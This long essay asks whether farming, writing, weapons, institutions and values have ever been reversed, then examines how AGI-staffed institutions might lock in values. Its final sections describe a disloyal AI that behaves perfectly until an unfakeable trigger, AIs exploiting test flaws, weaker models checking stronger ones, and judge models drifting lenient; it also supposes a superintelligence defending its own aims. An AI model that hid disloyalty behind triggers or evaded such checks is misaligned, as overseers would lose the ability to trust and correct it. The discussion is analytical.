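Britain may have partly reversed its move to farming. Stevens and Fuller (2012) argue in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* that cereals arrived in about 4000 BC, but that people lived mainly by herding between 3300 and 1500 BC. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* also reports dates from burnt grain that point to a sharp drop in farming on the British mainland. Bishop uses Scottish plant remains in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* to question whether the pattern holds for the whole of the British Isles. If Stevens and Fuller are right, the retreat lasted 1,800 years and accompanied a fall in population, which should make such a reversal easier.

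### Writing and printing

Whole societies have lost writing. In Greece, palace officials kept accounts in a script called Linear B. Around 1200 BC, during the collapse of Bronze Age states in the eastern Mediterranean, the palaces burned and the script disappeared. Greeks also stopped putting up large stone buildings and painting palace walls. As far as anyone can tell, Greeks on the mainland wrote nothing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

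Linear B was vulnerable because few people could read it and they used it almost entirely for administration. Once the palaces were gone, there were no accounts to keep and no reason to train scribes. But scribes in Egypt and the Near East kept working, so the Greeks could later learn writing from their neighbours instead of reinventing it.

Printing has had smaller setbacks. Japanese printers used movable type for about fifty years from the 1590s, then mostly returned to carved woodblocks, which suited their script and were easy to reuse. In Istanbul, the first press to print Ottoman Turkish largely stopped after its founder, Ibrahim Müteferrika, died in 1745, and revived only in 1784. Neither setback threatened printing elsewhere. Well over 200 European towns had had presses by 1500, and when a king suppressed a book, printers across the border often smuggled it in.

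### Fossil-fuelled industry

Lenton and Scheffer describe several feedback loops that kept the Industrial Revolution going. Cheap coal lowered the cost of goods, and the profits paid for more mines and machines. Coal and iron were so heavy that moving them required canals and railways, which opened new markets for cotton and other goods. Each investment made the next more worthwhile and the industrial system more expensive to abandon.

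Industry created a ratchet like that of farming. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser, mostly from fossil fuels, and by common estimates roughly half of humanity depends on the food it helps to grow. A country can partly reverse this kind of dependence when it has to. After Cuba lost its cheap Soviet oil around 1990, its farmers went back to ploughing with oxen, though the country kept using electricity, trucks and imported food.

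Coal is easier to replace than the industrial economy. London got a public coal-fired power station in 1882, and Britain closed its last one in 2024 without giving up electricity. Lenton and Scheffer report that the price of solar power fell by nearly 90% in a decade. People are replacing coal with newer technology rather than returning to the economy of 1750.

### Nuclear weapons

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory by 1996. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But nine states still have nuclear weapons, and the fewer warheads remain, the more a state gains by secretly keeping some.

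The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that the ability to design nuclear weapons could fade if everyone stopped for long enough, because it depends on skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Their argument challenges the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. The United States had a similar problem in the 2000s, when it needed more of a secret warhead material called Fogbank. It had dismantled the old plant, the records were poor and most of the experts had left, so making the material again took years.

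Still, the engineers succeeded, and they knew from the start that it was possible. Forgetting how to build nuclear weapons would probably delay a determined state rather than stop it. For the weapons to disappear, every state would have to give them up and keep trusting the others for decades.

### Tasmania's lost tools

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had lost technologies because too few people were left to learn from. At one site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared from the record.

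In Henrich's model, every learner copies the most skilled person available, usually with some loss. Let N be the number of people in the learning pool, α the amount by which a typical copy falls short of the original, and β the spread of the copies around that typical result. The best of N people is ahead of the average by β × ln N. An average copy of that person falls short by α − 0.577β. Skill improves if the lead is larger than the shortfall:

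average change in skill per generation = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

Suppose α is eight times β, as it might be for a hard skill such as making a fishing net. The skill then improves only if the pool has more than about 1,670 people. For an easier skill, with α six times β, about 230 are enough. Henrich puts the Tasmanian pool at roughly 800, so the harder skill would decay while the easier one went on improving. This matches his reading of the evidence, in which complex tools disappeared while stone tools became somewhat finer. These values of α and β are only illustrations, and Henrich had no measurements of them for real tools.

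He also argues that the cold coast did not make the missing tools useless. The people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a harsher climate and had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes. They were also in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) make the main critique in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The islanders went on making baskets, shelters and bark canoes, which are harder to make. Other supposed losses may never have happened. For example, fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but some of the earlier bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

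Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Henrich had shown that learning partly from parents slows the change without moving the threshold. But if people learn only from their parents, population size has no effect. Of eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, two supported it and six did not. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer toolkits.

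*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment with paper planes whose results went against the model. People who could copy one predecessor improved their planes over the generations, while people who could choose from two or four did not. Pools of one to four are much smaller than 800, so the experiment is weak evidence about Tasmania, and the six negative studies are stronger evidence.

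Isolation is a better explanation for why a lost tool stayed lost than for why it was lost in the first place. Whatever made the Tasmanians stop using bone points, they had no neighbours who could show them how to start again.

### Britain after Rome

Roman Britain had mass-produced pottery, tiled roofs, mortared stone buildings and many low-value coins. Roman rule ended around 410, and within a few decades nearly all of this was gone. Potters stopped using the wheel for about three centuries.

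A society that gives up a technology does not necessarily get back what it had before. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that after Roman rule ended, parts of the British economy fell below their pre-Roman level. People had bought their pots from specialists for generations, so when the trade networks failed, they lost the specialists and no longer had the local skills that the specialists had replaced.

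Builders in Constantinople finished the great dome of Hagia Sophia in the 530s, when hardly anyone in Britain was laying mortared stone. As with Greek writing, the techniques survived elsewhere and later returned to Britain.

### Japan and the gun

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularized the account that the Japanese then deliberately went back to the sword and kept to it for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853.

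Historians doubt much of this. The government did restrict gunmaking, but lords kept arsenals and their retainers practised gunnery. According to the historian David Howell, villagers owned large numbers of guns, mainly to protect crops from wild animals. Japan gave up fighting large battles and developing better weapons more than it gave up guns. It could do this because it was at peace internally and no foreign power was threatening it. Within about a decade of a foreign threat emerging, lords were buying modern rifles.

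The actual history is therefore a poor example of people renouncing a powerful technology, though it shows fairly well how much a retreat depends on having no rivals.

### Refusing or giving up a technology on purpose

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that biologists could clone an adult mammal. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, and nobody has produced convincing evidence of a cloned baby. Chinese researchers have cloned monkeys by a similar method, so the obstacle is no longer mainly technical. But people give up very little by not cloning humans, because it gives no army or company much of an advantage, few parents want it, and many attempts would end in miscarriage or a sick child. The temptation to edit the genes of human embryos was a little greater, and one person was enough to break the norm against it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced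 the birth of gene-edited twins.

Ozone-depleting chemicals are the best example of the world giving up a technology already in everyday use. Refrigerators, spray cans and foams relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

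Several things made this easier than it sounds. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes, so nobody had to give up refrigerators. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a commercial reason to join. Monitoring also worked. When factories in eastern China secretly made a banned gas in the 2010s, scientists noticed it in the atmosphere, and emissions soon fell.

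Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. The United States renounced them in 1969, and most states have joined the 1972 convention banning them. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory. Armies have used germs very little since the Second World War, but this is due as much to the weapons' drawbacks as to the ban. They are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side.

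### Why local retreats rarely become global

A calculation explains much of the pattern. Suppose ten societies use a technology, and each has an independent 30% chance of giving it up in some period. There is about a 97% chance that at least one gives it up, but only about a 6 in a million chance that all ten do. Any society that keeps the technology can teach it to the others again or use it to conquer them.

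The same arithmetic makes it less likely that every society will refuse a technology as the number of societies grows. If each of ten societies independently has a 10% chance of building something, the chance that none does is about 35%.

Both results depend on the societies acting independently, which they sometimes don't. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because governments changed course together. A worldwide catastrophe could make many societies lose a technology at once, and a closely connected world economy has fewer separate places where an old technique could survive.

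The obstacles to going back also differ in strength. Sunk infrastructure is probably the weakest, because railways and power stations wear out and people must then decide whether to replace them. Lost skills take longer to recover, though people can usually relearn them if someone still practises them or left good records. Competition lasts as long as there are rivals, so peace or an enforceable treaty can remove it. Dependence is the hardest obstacle to remove when people would starve without the technology, unless a substitute can do the same job.

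The table gives the clearest retreat in each case and the position of the world as a whole.

| Case | Clearest retreat | World as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Britain, cereals, about 1,800 years (disputed) | Practically irreversible |
| Writing | Greece, about 400 years | Practically irreversible |
| Printing | Ottoman Turkish printing, about 40 years | Practically irreversible |
| Fossil-fuelled industry | Cuba, partial, from about 1990 | Industry practically irreversible, fuel replaceable |
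| Nuclear weapons | South Africa, since about 1990 | Practically irreversible so far |
| Bone tools | Tasmania, over 3,000 years | Never lost |
| Wheel-made pottery | Britain, about 300 years | Never lost |
| Guns | Japan, partial, about 200 years | Never given up |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nearly everywhere | Reversed |
| Biological weapons | Most states, with secret cheating | Partly reversed |
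| Human reproductive cloning | – | Refused so far |

None of these technologies is strictly irreversible. People could stop farming tomorrow if they accepted billions of deaths. Strict irreversibility is easier to find in what a technology destroyed. Farmers bred cattle from the aurochs, a wild ox that died out in Poland in 1627, and returning to foraging would not bring it back.

### A handful of cases, chosen with hindsight

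The world has not reversed its adoption of farming, writing, printing, industry or nuclear weapons. But these five cases would be weak evidence that major transitions never reverse, even if they were independent draws from the same process. If each had a 45% chance of being reversed, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no reversals.

These changes are not independent either. Printing needed writing, industry needed farming, and nuclear weapons needed industry. Farming comes closest to a repeated experiment, since people began it separately in several places, but those regions later influenced one another.

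A bigger problem is how the cases were chosen, since people call something a great transition partly because it lasted. CFCs changed food storage in much of the world, but hardly anyone puts them on the list because a substitute replaced them so smoothly. Including them would make the record one reversal in six. Also, if farming had failed everywhere, there would probably be no historians to record it.

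Some of the cases are also very recent. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, whereas Britons had grown cereals for about 700 years before they apparently turned to herding.

The mechanisms are a better guide to a new transition than the count. For advanced AI, the questions are whether people would come to depend on it for food and income, whether a country that gave it up would fall behind its rivals, and whether anyone would still know how to do the work without it. It might be hard to undo in some of these ways but not others. The most advanced AI relies on a few chip factories and very large data centres. In this respect it resembles CFCs more than seeds, so at first it might be easier to stop than farming ever was.

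There is no precedent for a technology that resists its own removal. The obstacles to getting rid of wheat, printing presses and warheads all came from people or from what people needed, whereas a superintelligent system might have aims of its own and the ability to defend them.

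## How long have institutions and values lasted, and what ended them?

Most people could not give up farming because they would have starved. Many customs have lasted without any such pressure. Britain, for example, has kept to the left side of the road for centuries. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on which of several possible early events happened. The opposite view is that the effects of early events fade, so societies reach much the same state wherever they start.

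### How a small lead becomes permanent

A model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), shows when each view is right. In the model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn to improve it.

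Suppose a buyer gets 10 points for choosing the technology they prefer or 8 for choosing the other, plus 1 point for every earlier buyer who made the same choice.

| Buyer | Prefers | Points from A | Points from B | Chooses | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A | 3 |
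| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 4 |

Once A leads by three, even people who prefer B do better with A, so nobody buys B again. If buyers 3, 4 and 5 had preferred B, B would have won instead. Until then, the lead changes at random, as if each buyer tossed a coin, and one side takes an average of nine buyers to get three ahead. If a product gains only 1 extra point for every ten earlier buyers, the winner needs a lead of 21, which takes 441 buyers on average.

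The result is different if popularity makes a technology worse. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, and the market ends up evenly split whatever order the buyers came in. Early events therefore have lasting effects when people gain by doing what others already do, but not when they gain by doing something else.

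### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous supposed example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) explains that the inventor Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in the early 1870s to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By 1880, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. When touch typing arrived, teachers first taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Rival manufacturers switched to QWERTY because they could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain.

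David thought the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly better one in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s seemed to show that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. They explain in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) that Dvorak himself reportedly ran the Navy experiment, and that it used the first test score as the starting speed for the Dvorak group but the average of the first four scores for the QWERTY group. This difference cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. In a more careful government study in the 1950s, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly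 than matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY.

That study is good evidence that experienced typists shouldn't switch, but it isn't good evidence about which keyboard a beginner should learn. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reports estimates of Dvorak's advantage ranging from 2–6% to about 10%.

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was no accident. Neighbouring typebars were the most likely to jam, and in the text of a Mark Twain book, letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. They also point out that computer users can now rearrange their keys for free but hardly ever do.

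This shows that Sholes chose well for the machine of 1873, but not that his choice has stopped affecting what people use. Keyboards no longer have typebars, yet people still use the layout that suited typebars. Rearranging the keys would be easy, but people would have to learn to type again. QWERTY is good evidence that an early choice can last 150 years, but not that such a choice does much harm.

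Small coal wagons on British railways are a better example of a costly practice that lasted. Puffert cites an estimate that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But many firms owned the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of those firms had switched to larger ones. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

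Liebowitz and Margolis argue that markets usually escape such traps because the owner of a better technology can sell it at a loss until it catches on. This argument is reasonable for video recorders, but it applies much less to customs and moral values, which have no owner who could sell them at a loss.

### Do values last for centuries?

Economists have used modern data to test whether old values persist. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the idea that the plough pushed women out of farm work because it takes more upper-body strength than a hoe. They used language to match records of how pre-industrial peoples farmed to modern populations. After allowing for several other differences between countries, the share of women in paid work or looking for it was about 15 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used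 the plough than where nobody's had.

Peoples who already kept women at home may have been more likely to adopt the plough. To account for this possibility, the three researchers compared places whose soil and climate suited wheat and barley, which benefit from ploughing, with places that suited millet and sorghum, which benefit less. They also found the pattern among the children of immigrants, who had grown up under the same laws as their neighbours.

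*Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, compares German towns that had Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348–50. In many of these towns, but not all, people accused Jews of causing the plague and murdered them. Nearly six centuries later, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as common in the towns with a medieval pogrom, occurring in roughly 8% of them against 1% of the others. Those towns also gave the Nazi party more votes in 1928 and sent more antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

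The ratio is based on a small number of attacks. More than nine in ten towns with a medieval pogrom had no such attack in the 1920s. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that the attitude survived best where few newcomers arrived.

Six centuries is about 24 generations. If each generation passed on 90% of the difference between two towns, only 8% of it would remain. At 99%, almost four-fifths would remain. For a difference to be detectable after six centuries, each generation must have passed it on almost intact, or something else must have kept renewing it. The rate may vary between places, and *LATE for History* (2021) includes that variation in its account of what these studies measure.

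### Neighbouring places are not independent

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks many of these findings may be spurious. Nearby places tend to have similar climates, religions and incomes, among other things, so any two things that vary gradually across a map can look related. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) re-examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals, replacing their historical variables with random noise in which neighbouring places had similar values. In most of the studies, this noise commonly fitted the modern data better than the real historical variable did.

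If a study covers 100 countries, but they form ten regions in which all the countries are alike, it effectively has ten observations, and the true margin of error is about three times what the usual formula gives. A result that looks five standard errors from zero is then only 1.6 away, which could easily be chance. Very strong statistical links between events centuries apart are therefore suspicious, yet in *Understanding persistence* (2020), Kelly reports that 14 of 25 studies had results more than 3.3 standard errors from zero, and six of them had results more than 5.1 away.

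Statisticians have mostly responded with better methods. *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026) describes work by Müller and Watson, who proved that unrelated variables can appear related on a map just as two unrelated trends can over time. They suggest comparing differences between places instead of raw values. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) shows that the most common correction can still make results look too certain, whether it treats too few or too many places as neighbours. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) offer a new procedure, with a placebo test that replaces the historical event with noise.

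None of this proves that a particular study is wrong, and defenders can reply that the best ones don't rely only on comparisons across large regions. The German study compares towns in one country, many of them close together, so it is probably less vulnerable to this problem than the plough study, which compares whole countries. The evidence on immigrants' children supports the plough study less than it seems to, because even though the children all live in the United States, their parents came from countries that lie next to one another and share much besides the plough.

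Some values have probably lasted for centuries in some places. We still don't know how much of the past usually survives, and published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because journals have little reason to publish studies that find no lasting effect from events centuries earlier.

### Old names, new contents

Long-lived institutions seem to be easier evidence of persistence, but many have kept little more than their names.

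| Institution | Approximate age | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Papacy | Nearly 2,000 years by its own account | Condemned religious freedom in 1864, endorsed it as a right in 1965 |
| Japanese monarchy | At least 1,500 years | Military rulers held power for centuries, and since 1947 the emperor has been only a symbol |
| Roman Senate | Over 1,000 years before it disappeared | Went from directing an empire to little more than an honour |
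| University of Oxford | About 900 years | Trained mainly clergy for centuries, and gave women no degrees until 1920 |

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Robin Hanson argues that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any person, but that their values often change greatly. An institution may survive because it changes. A papacy that still condemned religious freedom would probably have fewer followers, and a Japanese emperor who had insisted on ruling might have lost the throne.

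Marriage within caste in India is a strong example of a rule that did last. The geneticist David Reich reports in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018) that some groups have married almost entirely among themselves for two or three thousand years, with fewer than 1% of marriages in each generation bringing in outsiders. Empires and religions rose and fell over the same period. The rule may have lasted because it works like Arthur's model. When everyone else marries within the group, a couple who break the rule risk losing their relatives' help and their children's chances of marriage, so each family has a reason to obey even if it dislikes the rule.

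As with great technological transitions, people mostly remember the institutions that lasted. These survivors show how long an institution can last, but estimating a typical lifespan from them would give too high a figure.

### Was the abolition of slavery bound to come?

Slavery existed in most large farming societies for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to free most slaves in its colonies in 1833. Within about 150 years of the 1807 ban, slavery was illegal almost everywhere. If abolition was bound to happen, at least one important value did not depend on early accidents.

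The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery when slavery stopped being useful to British capitalism. On this view, industry needed free workers and open markets, and campaigners mostly sped up a change that economic interests already favoured.

Seymour Drescher disputed this in *Econocide* (1977), showing that British slavery was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. Industrialisation did not always favour free labour. British cotton mills and the cotton gin, a machine for cleaning cotton, made slavery in the American South more profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.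 In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union ran industrial economies with millions of forced labourers.

The case that abolition was contingent owes most to the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he argues that many British people had long disliked slavery without acting against it. The loss of the American colonies made them anxious to prove their country's virtue, and a small network of Quakers and evangelicals was ready to use that anxiety. MacAskill draws on this work to suggest that slavery might still be widespread if events had gone differently.

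That is possible, but the history of one campaign is limited evidence for it. Enslaved people resisted everywhere, and those in Haiti freed themselves by revolution in the 1790s, before Britain banned the slave trade. If the British campaign had failed, another might have succeeded fifty years later.

The number of countries that abolished slavery is inconclusive evidence because they did not all decide independently. Britain pressed other governments with treaties and warships, and European empires imposed abolition on many of the places they ruled. Countries that copy or coerce one another are not separate cases, which is the same problem Kelly raised about neighbouring towns. Abolition was also reversible at first. France abolished slavery in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and the final ban came only in 1848.

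Abolition could almost certainly have happened at a different time. It is much harder to say whether slavery would have ended eventually, because we can observe only one history.

### What has ended regimes and values

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have ended past regimes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, new technology, and internal rebellion. It argues that advanced AI could weaken all four. Environmental disasters have also ended regimes.

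Conquest is the cause with the clearest record. It ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, and found that about a quarter of them ended violently, nearly all before 1945. But conquest removes rulers more reliably than it removes values. The Manchus who conquered China in the seventeenth century kept its civil service examinations and its Confucian officials.

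Since 1945, insiders have overthrown more dictators than foreign armies have. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. Many of these coups replaced one general with another, so they are better evidence that leaders were insecure than that their systems were.

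The evidence on leaders' deaths seems contradictory. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz found that when dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, the regime survived in 92% of cases. Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people didn't age.

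Both can be right if a regime survives while its policies change. The Chinese Communist Party has stayed in power since Mao Zedong died in 1976, but by 2002 it was admitting private business owners as members. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken separated the effect of a leader's death from the conditions around it by comparing assassination attempts that succeeded with ones that failed, often by luck. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Assassination may have different effects from natural death, but this is unusually good evidence that a single leader's death can change how a country is governed.

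Ordinary people's values also change between generations, both because older people die and because others change their minds. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2022. A little under half of adults in 2022 were children or not yet born in 1996. If all of them had supported same-sex marriage and support among older adults had stayed at 27%, the total would have been only about 60%, so millions of people must have changed their minds.

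Governments can also change values on purpose. In eighteenth-century eastern Japan, parents killed so many of their newborns that each generation was smaller than the last. Local rulers began to register pregnancies and pay poor families to raise their children, while wealthy villagers and scholars campaigned against the practice. By 1850, without the region being conquered or its government overthrown, a typical couple was raising four or five children, as the historian Fabian Drixler describes in *Mabiki* (2013).

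The evidence about environmental shocks is harder to interpret because similar shocks have been followed by different outcomes. Severe droughts coincided with the collapse of many Maya cities between about 800 and 1000, but other societies have survived severe droughts. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people. In England the shortage of workers helped peasants escape serfdom, while lords in much of eastern Europe tightened their control over peasants in the following centuries. The historian Robert Brenner argued that this difference depended on the balance of power between lords and peasants in each region.

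### New technology on both sides

New technology has brought down some institutions and strengthened others. Printing is the usual example of one that weakened an old authority. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that European cities with a printing press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. He used distance from Mainz, where European printing began, to separate the effect of the press from other causes. But distance from Mainz is the kind of gradual geographic pattern that Kelly warns about, since ideas, merchants and armies also spread outwards from Germany. The press probably helped the Reformation, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

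Printing had almost the opposite effect in China. From the tenth century, printers produced the Confucian classics in large numbers, and candidates for government office studied them for examinations that were held until 1905. Cheaper books led more people to compete for office, and all of them had to master the official texts.

Radio first slowed the Nazis' rise in Germany and then, within a few years, helped it. Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), compared areas with good and poor reception. While the democratic government controlled political news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took control of the broadcasts, radio won the Nazis votes and later new party members. Its antisemitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and turned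 people against the message in places with little such history.

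## Could superintelligence make institutions or values permanent?

Every regime so far has depended on people, who grow old, change their minds and sometimes rebel. AGI could do their work without these weaknesses. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution staffed by AGI could pursue almost any aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

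Their argument concerns what is possible, not what is likely, and it requires only AI about as capable as people. They assume the institution has no serious rival, perhaps because most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to create it. Superintelligence could help an institution reach this position but could also make it harder to hold, because some of the safeguards they propose work only if the AI is no cleverer than whoever checks it.

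To last that long, the institution would have to store its values without loss, build AI that follows them, keep that AI's aims from drifting, and defeat anything that threatened it.

### Storing values

Writing preserves only a little of what its author thought. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about gene editing, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to work out what they would have said. With AGI, an institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders. Officials could then run the stored mind and ask it new questions as they came up.

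Keeping the data intact is the easy part. Suppose the institution keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and repairs them every year to match the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year. If errors are independent, the chance of that is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is about 0.03% a year, which is low but adds up over centuries. Extra copies reduce it very quickly.

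| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one year | In 1,000 years | In a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | Almost certain |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.001% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 1 in 1.7 trillion | Negligible | Less than 1 in a million |

The same trick protects calculations. Several machines perform each stage, and the next stage starts from the most common answer.

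All of these figures assume that copies fail independently. An earthquake that destroys a data centre destroys every copy in it, so the institution would have to spread its copies across the Earth and eventually across space. But distance doesn't protect against a fault that reaches every copy, such as a bad software update. If such a fault has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, adding copies can't bring the yearly risk below 0.1%, and the risk over 1,000 years is 63%.

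### Building AI that follows them

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Nobody has solved it, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that making institutions or values permanent would require solving only a fairly easy version, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough. An institution without rivals could also use slow and expensive alignment methods, because nobody could overtake it by using riskier AI.

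Founders might prefer an AI to a long line of human successors even if the AI only mostly shared their values. The AI would never have to hand over power, whereas each human successor might share the founders' values a little less than the last.

Even a well-aligned AI would make mistakes, but they would be accidents, not attempts to bring the institution down. Accidents would rarely destroy an institution with backups everywhere.

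To check an AI's loyalty, the institution could run thousands of copies of it through simulated crises. But a disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw a signal that no tester can fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The institution would therefore also need to read the AI's internal workings.

Testing is much less reliable when the AI is cleverer than the testers, because it may notice flaws in a test that they missed. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that the institution could never improve its AI, or could improve it in small steps, with many slightly weaker systems checking each stronger one. If the institution stopped improving its AI, it would have to make sure that nobody else improved theirs.

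### Preventing drift

Error correction ensures that a computer keeps the same data and runs the same program, but the program may still reach different conclusions after learning new facts. An AI has to keep learning to act competently, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of what it knows, as people's seem to be, learning may change those values.

Even perfectly stable values can become unclear when the world changes. Suppose the founders want to preserve "one adult, one vote" forever, and centuries later people can copy themselves in an afternoon. The rule doesn't settle how to count the copies. If every copy gets a vote, whoever can afford the most copies wins the election. If all the copies of a person share one vote, people who have lived separate lives for decades each have almost no say.

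Current AI models already interpret the same words differently in different settings. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports this in models asked to judge whether an AI's answers broke certain rules. In one case, an AI had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked a longer set of rules that included the same one.

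The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and nearly always made the models more lenient. Extra copies would not correct an error that every judge makes in the same direction. Liao and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by training the judge and writing clearer rules, so this particular fault may be fixable once someone notices it.

The main remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to go back to the original mind. The institution could start several fresh copies, tell them only what they need to know about a dilemma, and give each copy the arguments in a different order. If their verdicts depend on the order, something other than the founders' values is affecting the decision. Copies that have learned little could also supervise better-informed ones, and object if those copies start to break a rule the founders never wanted broken. For routine work, the institution could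 keep resetting its AI systems to a state it had already tested.

These methods would probably catch gross disloyalty, but they are less helpful for questions on which the founders had no view. If none of the founders thought about copied voters, for example, a fresh copy of a founder's mind is making a new decision, and whoever writes its briefing can influence the result.

An institution that feared change enough could refuse to consider such questions. It could choose a safe but inferior option, ban arguments that might destabilise its AI, and in the extreme case stop all philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and his colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but they are less sure of this, and of alignment, than of storage and defence.

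### Defeating threats

Natural disasters would rarely threaten an institution of machines. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

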